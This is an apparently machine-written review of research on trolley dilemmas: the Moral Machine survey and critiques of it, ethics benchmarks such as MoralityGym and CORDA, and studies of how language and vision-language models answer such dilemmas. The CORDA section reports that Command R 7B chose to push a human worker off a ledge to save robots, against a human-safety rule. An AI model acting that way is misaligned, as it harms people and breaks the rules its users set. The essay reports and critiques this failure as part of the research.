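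$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{\text{young groups spared}}{\text{young groups shown}} - \frac{\text{old groups spared}}{\text{old groups shown}}$$

Suppose 200 people each choose between a young group and an old group. For half of them, the car has to swerve to spare the young group. For the other half, it has to stay on course. With invented counts:

| | People who spare the young | People who spare the old |
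|---|---|---|
| Car must swerve to spare the young | 60 | 40 |
| Car must stay on course to spare the young | 80 | 20 |

The young group survives in 140 of the 200 decisions and the old group in 60, so the AMCE for age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the same 200 decisions, people chose to stay on course 40 + 80 = 120 times and to swerve 80 times, so the AMCE for staying on course is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Where the real website showed some combinations more often than others, the researchers reweighted the answers to compensate.

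An AMCE can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the feature makes no systematic difference (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*). In the Moral Machine, the AMCE for age was 0.49, so when choosing between a younger group and an older one, users spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time.

An AMCE of 0.49 doesn't mean people value a young life 49 per cent more. If everyone thought a child's life counted 1 per cent more than an adult's, and the two sides were otherwise equal, everyone would spare the child and the AMCE would be 1. The AMCE also doesn't measure how many people hold the preference. A value of 0.49 could arise if 49 per cent of decisions favoured the young on principle and the other 51 per cent ignored age and split evenly.

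### What the users preferred

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Next came sparing people who cross legally, followed by people of higher status, fitter people and female characters. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course, with an AMCE of only 0.06 for staying on course. The weak preference for staying on course is surprising because the difference between acting and letting things happen is central to Thomson's switch case.

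The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Users spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than the adult and a cat 16 points less often. They most often spared a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

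- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some countries and territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. These are mostly differences of degree. Users in nearly all countries favoured women, for example.

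Some of the differences follow social conditions. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, users favoured high-status characters more. The researchers took these patterns as a sign that the answers weren't just random clicking. That seems right, but the patterns don't show that the users in any one country were typical of its population.

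The people who took the Moral Machine test probably weren't representative of the public. They chose to visit the website, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, the researchers reweighted the answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and only the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably. Reweighting helps, but as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes, for example, that the women who took the test resemble the women who didn't. The 40 million decisions make the random error tiny but don't correct for self-selection.

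### When people can choose equal treatment

The most important challenge is to the two-option format. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that a test that forces people to choose between men and women can't reveal whether they would rather ignore gender. They asked roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain how companies should program self-driving cars. One group of 1,129 had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Another group of 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

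When forced to choose, people gave answers similar to the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7 per cent saved women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it for gender and about 80 per cent chose it for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The result for gender shows how a forced choice can make a tie-breaker look like a firm conviction. Someone who thinks gender shouldn't matter but has to choose may pick women for some slight reason, and nearly everyone else may do the same.

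Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white characters. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that the first two answers mentioned killing while the third mentioned only equal treatment, which made it more attractive. One could describe the same policy as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, of 843 Americans, they changed the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. This wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8 per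 cent fitness and 84.7 per cent status.

The reply also included new evidence. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could set a slider for each feature, for instance between saving a baby and saving an elderly person, and the middle meant that the feature shouldn't count. The researchers reported the final positions for 585,531 users. The table compares the three methods for six features.

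| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Strongly favour more | Most save more | Strongly favour more |
| Age | Strongly favour the young | About 80% treat equally | Strongly favour the young |
| Legal crossing | Favour the lawful | Depends on wording; 53% save the lawful in the second study | Strongly favour the lawful |
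| Status | Favour higher status | 85% ignore it in the second study | Mostly equal |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | 93–98% treat equally | Mostly equal |
| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | 89% ignore it in the second study | Mostly equal |

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Under both methods that let people choose equal treatment, they want cars to save more lives and to ignore status, gender and fitness. The main dispute is about age, where the sliders are weaker evidence than they appear because each one started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices. Almost everyone moved at least one slider, but anyone who left the age slider alone gave the website's estimate as their answer. Bigman and Gray's first study has the opposite problem, because its wording favoured equality.

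Awad and colleagues also argued that users who wanted to ignore age could have decided on other grounds, and that if millions had done this, age would have ranked last. But age would have ranked last only if nearly everyone had done this. As the arithmetic above shows, users could have ignored age in half of the decisions and the AMCE would still have been about 0.5.

Some people may not have settled views. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 students whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, protect the passenger or choose at random. After a ten-minute discussion in small groups, some of which included a disguised chatbot, 20.5 per cent changed their answer. Those who had started with the random option were the most likely to change. The estimate for that group is very imprecise, and choosing at random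 isn't the same as ignoring gender or age, since it also ignores the number of lives. Still, the result suggests that people aren't firmly committed to some egalitarian answers.

### What experts say when pressed

The people who build self-driving cars may think differently from the public. Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts for *All things equal* (2025). Most worked in Western countries. Thirty-three had worked directly on self-driving cars, ten had more general experience of AI, automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

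Each expert considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians, about whom the expert knows nothing. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the experts' minds.

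Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases and eight changed it in both. Six changed it only in the first case and two only in the second. Another 11 wavered without committing, and six avoided answering. One of those six said the car should decide based on how risk is distributed, which is close to how planners work.

The most common reason experts gave for changing or keeping their view was the number of lives, which 17 of them cited. Some also argued that a car should give a group more room because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. One expert thought that saving a school bus full of children would look better for the company, but admitted that killing one person wouldn't look good either. Another objected to deciding by the number of lives and used a version of Thomson's surgeon example, pointing out that hospitals don't take a healthy person's organs to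 save ten patients.

Ten experts said that cars should obey the rules of the road, and some of them held to this even if more people died. Ten also appealed to responsibility, and eight of them gave it as a reason not to change their minds about the boulder, however many passengers were in the car. They thought the passengers had accepted the risk of travelling, unlike the pedestrian on the pavement. One applied this even to children in the car, because their parents had put them there. This reasoning is close to Lawlor's argument against swerving. The Moral Machine captured responsibility only in part, by varying whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

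Five experts cared whether the people were good or bad, and three insisted that the car should protect its occupants regardless of how many others were at risk. The experts resemble the public in this more than one might expect, since judging character is the kind of thing critics say a car can't do.

Because the follow-up questions differed between interviews, Milford and colleagues can't say whether experts care more about numbers than about rules. The counts show how often each reason came up, and 46 people can't represent a whole industry. The study is more useful for the reasons it collected, which the Moral Machine doesn't record. A user who spares three pedestrians instead of one passenger might be counting lives or might think the passenger accepted the risk.

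### Opinions about certain outcomes

All of these studies record what people say they prefer, and in most of them the outcomes are certain. In the Moral Machine, the car has identified everyone correctly and whoever it hits will die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but needed them to keep the project manageable. Bonnefon and colleagues also left out uncertainty, and gave an example of a question their surveys couldn't answer. A car could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, where its passenger would have a better chance of surviving than the motorcyclist would in a collision. People's preferences between two certain deaths don't show whether the car should swerve, because that depends on how much better the passenger's chance is.

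Awad and colleagues wanted their results to start a public conversation. They offered the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for it, even if policymakers ended up rejecting them. They pointed out that favouring the young conflicts with German guidelines from 2017, and said this didn't mean that governments should follow public opinion. But they thought policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, because people might refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose behaviour offended them. A later article, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, describes the website as a way of creating a "crowdsourced picture of human opinions".

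The 2018 paper is less cautious in places. It presents as a welcome prospect that communities could decide what is right and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The data can't support this without a further argument for why a car should have to follow the majority preference of a self-selected sample about unrealistic cases. Other researchers have nevertheless used the answers as a standard for scoring machines.

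## Whether moral dilemmas can serve as a benchmark

To turn a survey into a test, researchers need a set of cases, a target answer for each case, and a way to measure how far a machine's choices are from the target. The Moral Machine provides the cases, and its users' average answers can provide the target. A simple measure of distance compares the machine's AMCEs with the users':

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_j (m_j - h_j)^2}$$

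Here *m*ⱼ is the machine's AMCE for feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is the users' AMCE, and a smaller *d* is a better score.

Suppose two machines match the users on everything except age, where the users' AMCE was 0.49. One ignores age, so its AMCE is 0. The other spares the younger group almost every time and has an AMCE of 0.98. Both are 0.49 from the target and get the same score, although they would treat an elderly pedestrian very differently. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted machines to ignore age, as the first one does.

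In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) proposed a public database of dilemmas for testing machines and built a prototype. In one example, a child trips in front of the entrance to a narrow tunnel as a car approaches. The car must hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. They coded each option as eight ones and zeros, one for each feature that might matter, such as harm to the owner, harm to someone else, damage to property or loss of privacy. Driving straight on becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and swerving becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Software can read these codes, but they don't determine which option is better.

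Bjørgen and colleagues saw this problem and thought philosophers' dilemmas were less interesting as benchmarks than two other kinds of case. Some choices are trivial for people but not for a machine, such as whether to bake its user a cake or kill him. Others arise only for machines. For example, a lorry could prevent a terrorist attack by taking control from a driver who is about to run people over, but robbers could then stop any such lorry by standing in front of it.

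Other researchers were keener on the classic cases. LaCroix quotes Vincent Bonnemains and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that it "seems legitimate" to start from these cases when designing an automated ethical judgement.

### A target made by voting

The most ambitious use of the Moral Machine's data was a system for making the decisions themselves. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described each outcome as a list of features *x*, such as the number of victims and their ages, and estimated a list of weights *β* for each voter. In their model, the probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

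$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(\beta \cdot x - \beta \cdot y)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows.

The system then averages everyone's weights, and the car picks the available outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, this outcome would be a winner under almost any common voting rule, so there is no need to choose between those rules. They meant the system as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what it should do.

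A drawback of averaging weights is that it can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this for a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally. A minority of 30 per cent always gets its way in less than 30 per cent of the cases where the groups disagree. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the minority's share of these disputes is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This share falls as the groups' weights move further apart. A 30 per cent minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes when the groups' arrows are at right angles, and about 13 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

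Feffer and colleagues also found that if both groups misreport their preferences to get their way, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome where each group keeps to a fixed strategy. This matters less for the existing data, because Moral Machine users had little reason to think their answers would control a car. But the result about honest voters shows that the "correct" answers depend on the method of combining votes as well as on the votes themselves.

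They also depend on which features the designers include. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race out of such a system is itself an ethical choice. That choice is surely right, but the designers made it without asking the voters.

### LaCroix's objection

LaCroix thinks that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a mistake in principle. His argument has four premises:

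1. A benchmark needs a correct answer for each case.
2. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no correct answer.
3. Researchers therefore use the average answer from a survey instead.
4. An average answer is a fact about people's opinions, not about what is right.

A high score shows only that a machine's answers match those of the people surveyed, not that the machine acts ethically.

Premise 2 comes from a view about what dilemmas are for. Philosophers change the details of a case until people's reactions change, then look for a difference that explains why. On LaCroix's account, the conclusion always takes the form "if you have these intuitions, this principle explains them". Foot used her tram case to help explain why steering towards one workman seems different from framing an innocent man, not to test whether people gave the right answer about the tram.

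LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, add that premise 1 depends on a controversial assumption, because a benchmark for ethics makes sense only if there are moral facts that people can discover. Many philosophers reject moral realism, the view that there are such facts. Emotivists think "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take sides, but they object that AI researchers assume realism without noticing.

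An anti-realist could reply that if there are no moral facts, agreement with people is the best thing left to measure. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses the point, because researchers often present agreement with people as if it were ethics. He worries that a company could call its car "ethical" because the car did well on a set of trolley cases.

This is a fair worry, but it is mostly about what people call the score. A benchmark called "agreement with Moral Machine users" would be accurately named. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to this. They acknowledge that they are working without agreed ethical principles, and they describe the winning outcome as the one society considers least catastrophic. But they then propose that a car should act on the result, which the survey alone can't justify.

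LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if moral realism were true, because no dataset can cover the long tail of situations that a machine might meet. The same argument would rule out driving tests, which don't cover every situation on the road either. Yet a learner who fails one probably shouldn't be driving. Incomplete coverage is a good reason to be cautious when a machine passes an ethics benchmark, but it doesn't justify ignoring a failure.

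### Testing without a disputed answer

Premise 2 is too strong as well, because one option in a dilemma can still be clearly better. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut up his healthy visitor. LaCroix himself mentions in a footnote that the vast majority of people in surveys would pull the switch. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore gender. If a machine harvested the visitor's organs or picked its victims by gender, almost everyone would conclude that something had gone wrong without needing a theory of metaethics.

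LaCroix could answer that near-unanimous opinion is still only opinion. He makes a similar point about Edmund Gettier's thought experiments, which convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. LaCroix thinks we learn more about philosophers than about knowledge from the experiments' success. He may be right, but by that standard we couldn't even test whether a machine knows to bake the cake. His objection is much stronger for cases where people are divided, such as whether to favour the young.

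Some tests that use moral dilemmas, such as tests of consistency, don't need a correct answer. A researcher can present the same case twice with the options in a different order, or change a detail that shouldn't matter. If the machine's answer changes, it has made a mistake in at least one version, whichever answer is right. But this test is easy to pass, because a machine that always stays on course is consistent.

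Another possibility is to test how well a machine predicts the spread of opinion. A machine that always spares the younger group matches most of the Moral Machine's answers but misses the quarter that went the other way. A test could instead score the machine's estimate of how often people spare the young. This would be a good test of knowledge about people, but it wouldn't help a car much, because a car has to choose one action even when opinion is divided.

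A trolley score would also be more useful if it predicted how a machine or a person would judge other cases, but there is some evidence that it doesn't for people. Dahl and Oftedal (2018), in *Trolley Dilemmas Fail to Predict Ethical Judgment in a Hypothetical Vaccination Context*, asked 68 members and staff of ethics committees about trolley cases and vaccine trials. Both involve sacrificing some people for the benefit of many, but answers to one failed to predict answers to the other. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues more generally that such dilemmas reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgement. If he is right, a machine that chooses to push the heavy man off the bridge hasn't shown that it would make utilitarian judgements in other cases.

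### Stating the rules first

Another way to avoid LaCroix's objection is to state the moral rules in advance and score how well a machine follows them. Those rules then define the correct answer. Rosen and colleagues took this approach in MoralityGym, whose simulated worlds are small grids where a robot can walk, pull levers and push people.

They call a ranked list of rules a morality chain. For each rule *i*, the robot gets a mark *M*ᵢ from 0 to 1 for how well it complied, and its overall score is a weighted average of the marks:

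$$M = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i M_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

The constant *β* is the smallest difference in a mark that anyone cares about. (It is unrelated to the voters' weights above.) With two rules and a *β* of 0.01, the lower rule has a weight of 1 and the higher rule a weight of 200, so even a tiny improvement on the higher rule outweighs everything below it.

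In one world, the robot can do nothing and let a trolley kill five people, pull a lever so that it kills three others, or push one person in front of it, which kills only that person. One rule forbids causing harm by a direct personal act such as pushing. The other says to minimise deaths, and its mark is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The formula gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
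|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the order of the two rules turns the worst action into the best one, and the scoring doesn't require anyone to discover a moral fact. The table also shows a weakness in the overall score. When the ban on personal harm ranks first, a robot that lets five people die instead of three scores only 0.002 lower, so anyone who saw only the overall score would miss the two extra deaths.

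Rosen and colleagues trained several robots by trial and error, with 100 points for reaching a goal and a penalty of one point per step. The robot that also lost points for breaking the moral rules had the best score in all 14 combinations of world and rule order that they tabulated. In the standard switch case, with minimising harm to humans ranked first among the rules, it scored 0.935, compared with 0.037 for a robot trained only to reach the goal and 0.297 for one that acted at random.

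The random robot did surprisingly well in another world, where it could sacrifice itself, push or switch. It scored 0.955, while two robots trained with standard methods for respecting safety limits scored 0.849 and 0.625. This is probably because the most heavily weighted rule forbids harming people by pushing them, which a robot moving at random rarely does. So a high score doesn't always require understanding the situation.

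The best robot's result should also be interpreted carefully, because Rosen and colleagues calculated its penalties from the same rules they used to score it. The robot learned the rules it was trained on, but a designer would also want to know whether it would follow them in new settings. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can't represent a conflict between two rules of equal force, because it ranks every rule above or below every other. The benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest dilemmas.

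### Following rules that seem wrong

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) applied the same scoring to language models. They wrote 90 dilemmas, 15 in each of six categories, including trolleys, medicine, scarce resources and choices between humans and robots. They used four rankings of the rules, two that begin with minimising harm to humans and two that begin with avoiding direct personal harm to humans. Ten small and medium-sized models answered each dilemma without any rules and then with a ranking in the prompt. The researchers shuffled the labels on the options so that a model couldn't do well by always picking the first one.

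With the rules in the prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.924. The researchers also checked whether each model's usual choice was the best one under the ranking. In 14.0 to 27.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, that choice was wrong both before and after the model saw the rules. In 47 to 60 per cent, it was wrong at first and correct once the model had the rules.

Giving a model the rules raised its average score by only 0.013 to 0.050, even though that effect sounds big. The weights may explain the difference. If many of the corrected choices involved only lower-ranked rules, correcting them would barely change the score, just as the two extra deaths barely changed it in the table.

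The models followed the rules least well when the rules required direct violence. All ten pulled the switch in over 90 per cent of runs. But nine usually refused to push someone off the footbridge, even when the ranking required it, and most let five patients die instead of killing a healthy one for his organs. Singh and colleagues count these refusals as failures and suspect that safety training is the cause.

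CORDA tests whether models follow instructions, and these are failures to do so. Singh and colleagues call this ability "moral controllability" and say that they don't endorse any of the four rankings. But everybody Thomson asked would also have refused to push the man. A model can therefore lose marks for giving the answer most people think is right, and would gain them by pushing him. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might reasonably want to know whether it follows instructions and also whether it gives the answers most people think are right, but these are separate questions.

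Other errors are harder to defend. In one case, the model Command R 7B had to choose between one maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a burning building, under rules that put human safety first. Its answer was to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that the robots could help rescue humans in future. Whatever one thinks about ethics, this answer breaks the rule it is presented as following. CORDA is good at catching this sort of mistake. Its results may not apply to the most capable models, since Singh and colleagues tested none with more than 26 billion parameters.

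### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to train a self-driving car's software directly on dilemmas. Their system would take over when braking can't prevent a collision, and choose to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions.

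A rulebook supplied two target answers for each scenario. The utilitarian target was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian target, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, was always to stay on course.

A system can get a perfect Kantian score by ignoring its input and never swerving. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat this half of the experiment only as a check that their training software worked. The target is also an odd reading of Kant, who objected to using people merely as a means, and swerving into an empty lane uses nobody. The paper's optional Kantian penalty applies only to swerves that injure someone, so a harmless swerve would incur no penalty even though the target answer counts it as wrong.

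The utilitarian half was meant to be the real experiment. Two college-level raters with no training in ethics looked at pairs of possible actions and picked the more ethical one. The researchers fitted a reward model, which gives each action a score *R*, so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This learned score made up 70 per cent of the system's reward during training, and a fixed set of safety terms made up the rest. After two million training steps, the system matched the utilitarian target in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent).

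The utilitarian answer was "swerve left" in 100 of the 200 scenarios, "keep course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40, so a system that always swerved left would have matched half of them. The trained system never swerved left. With only 40 test scenarios, its true rate of matching the utilitarian answers could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 28 to 58 per cent, so the test can't show whether it was better or worse than always swerving left.

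Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low score to the raters, who they say preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and they say the system learned human ethics as people practise it. The pattern of errors doesn't fit this explanation well. A dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving right as much as swerving left. But if the test scenarios had the same mix of answers as the full set, about 20 had an answer other than "swerve left", and the system got 17 of those right. It seems to have done nearly everything the utilitarian target required except turn left. That looks more like a fault in training, unless the scenarios with "swerve left" as the answer differed in some other way.

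Even if the explanation is correct, it covers only what two people preferred. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, although in their abstract they write about what "humans" reward. They also kept no statistics on how often the people who applied the rulebook agreed with each other.

When they removed the raters' feedback and trained the system on a fixed reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. This can't be the result of one run through the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90.0 per cent and 37 would be 92.5, so it isn't clearly comparable with the 42.5 per cent. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because the input already contains the number of pedestrians in each direction. A one-line program that picks the smallest number would match the utilitarian target every time, apart from ties.

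The scores measure how often a network reproduces a simple rule, with or without interference from two people's opinions. They don't measure whether the rule is right or whether a car could count the pedestrians in time. Mbrice and colleagues also disabled the brake, on the grounds that the system takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision. But braking is the most useful thing a car can do, and it can still make a collision much less deadly, as it does for the pedestrian behind the van.

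## How language models answer trolley problems

Most of the machines that researchers test on trolley problems are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can't drive. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then use people's feedback to train it to answer questions. In a typical test, researchers give the model a written description of a dilemma and ask which group the car should spare. Because the test involves only text, they can run thousands of cases and compare models of very different sizes.

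### Size and agreement with Moral Machine users

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, counting different sizes, versions and settings of the same model separately. They ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those that write out their reasoning first take longer, so they answered 5,000.

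From these answers, Takemoto calculated an AMCE, or average effect, for each of the nine features and scored each model by its distance *d* from the Moral Machine's users. Larger models tended to be closer, and the curve that fitted best was

$$d = c\,S^{-0.10}$$

where *S* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79, so the distance falls by about 21 per cent. To halve the distance, a model would have to be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times larger.

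The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for about half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. The rest comes from other differences between models, such as how their makers trained them. A curve in which the distance falls steadily with the logarithm of size fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.47. The data therefore show that larger models tend to agree more with users but don't establish the exact formula, which matters for predicting how a much larger model would answer.

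Models that reason before they answer were closer to the users than other models of the same size, especially among small models. Takemoto estimates that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 per cent at 10 billion and 9 per cent at 100 billion, and makes almost no difference at a trillion. Takemoto suggests that very large models may already do much of what reasoning helps smaller models do.

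Takemoto had to use estimated sizes for the closed models, including GPT and Claude, because their makers don't publish them. Placing a new closed model on the curve would require a similar guess. Release date made no difference once Takemoto accounted for size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to rule out gradual improvement. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, an earlier study that Takemoto co-wrote, covered several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, but too few models to fit a curve.

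The distance is hard to interpret too. A machine that tossed a coin for every dilemma would have AMCEs of 0. The users' three strongest AMCEs were all about 0.5 or more, so the coin-tosser's distance from the users would be at least √3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.85. In Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine study, the distance was 0.852 for GPT-4o, 1.015 for GPT-3.5 and 1.225 for Llama 2. In Takemoto's simplest fit, a typical trillion-parameter model has a distance of about 0.7, which is closer to the users than the coin-tosser but still far from them.

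A low distance from users' choices isn't clearly good. A model that ignored gender, fitness and status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would score worse than one that copied the users' forced choices. Takemoto writes that "human-aligned moral capabilities" emerge with scale, but also that the score measures agreement only with the average preferences of mostly Western users, not with any universal moral standard. The second description is more accurate, and it is close to LaCroix's objection that agreement with a survey isn't ethics.

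### Personas and moral theories

An average over 10,000 dilemmas can hide how easily a model changes its answers. Kim and colleagues began each dilemma with a sentence assigning the model a persona, such as a conservative person or someone with a PhD. They used 14 personas in seven opposing pairs and measured the distance between the answers of each pair, again using the nine AMCEs.

The distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, far more than between any of its other pairs. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive one people of lower status. Among the Moral Machine's real users, conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, and the largest differences were between age groups and between men and women. No group of users reversed any of the nine average preferences. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less stable than GPT-4o,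 and nearly a fifth of their decisions did not match people's. Some personas moved them towards sparing pets over humans.

This comparison is slightly unfair because the users answered as themselves, while the models were told to play a part. A person asked to answer like a typical progressive might exaggerate too. The study still shows that GPT-4o caricatures political groups, at least in these dilemmas. It also shows that one sentence in a prompt can reverse a preference, so anyone building a product on such a model would need to control that sentence.

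Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, varied the moral theory instead. They told 14 models to act as an ethics expert. In nine of the ten versions of the prompt, they also told the models to follow a particular theory or value. The models then answered 27 trolley problems from a popular website, some classic and some absurd, and explained each answer. The table gives the average results.

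| Instruction | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| No theory | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology (moral duties) | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Most of this variation is desirable in a model that follows instructions, since a utilitarian should pull the lever more often than someone who puts family first. Oddly, when told to follow deontology, which is based on moral duties, the models pulled the lever nearly as often as they did with no theory. Their explanations also contradicted their answers more often than under any other instruction. Ding and colleagues say that their instructions for deontology often include never harming innocent people, but that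 the models go back to weighing consequences when the stakes are high.

In the classic switch case, every model pulled the lever when it had no theory to follow. Every model also chose to sacrifice itself to save five people. The share that chose self-sacrifice fell to 69 per cent under deontology and to 29 per cent when the models were told to obey the law.

Each model answered each combination of dilemma and instruction only once, so the study can't separate the effect of an instruction from random variation in a single case. Ding and colleagues' comparison of the models with the website's visitors is unreliable because they put public support for self-sacrifice at 82 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another.

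### Pictures and neurons

A self-driving car has to respond to a scene rather than a written description. Researchers can test the same dilemma in both forms with vision-language models, which learn from images as well as text and can describe and reason about a scene in words. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They gave each model a dilemma as a short text, as a long caption the model had written from a picture, or as the picture itself, which looked like a scene from a video game and had the text of the dilemma written on it.

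One experiment varied how many people an action would save and how many it would kill, from saving one by killing ten to saving ten by killing one. With text, the probability that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the action saved more people and killed fewer. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. For LLaVA, an older model with little safety training, the probability rose from about 0.1 with text to nearly 1 with pictures, regardless of how many people would be saved or killed. With pictures, LLaVA would therefore kill ten people to save one, which is impermissible under every moral theory discussed here.

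With pictures, Llama's answers also no longer differed between plans that used someone's death as a means and plans in which the death was a side effect, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect. With text, the odds that it would act were about a third lower if the death was a means.

Long captions changed how the models responded to numbers much less than pictures did, so the extra detail alone doesn't explain the result. The models could also transcribe the text in the pictures almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast human intuition, which overrides careful reasoning. But the experiments measure only the answers, and a simpler explanation is that a model can read a number when asked but give it too little weight when deciding what to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the numbers much more consistently across the three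 formats, and the larger of two Qwen models did better than the smaller, so the weakness is probably not built into this kind of model.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined the neurons of a small model while it answered. They used a tool that lists the neurons that respond most strongly to a prompt, with a description of each written by another AI system. In 31 trolley prompts, they kept the choice between one life and five but changed either the mechanism for diverting the trolley or who the people were.

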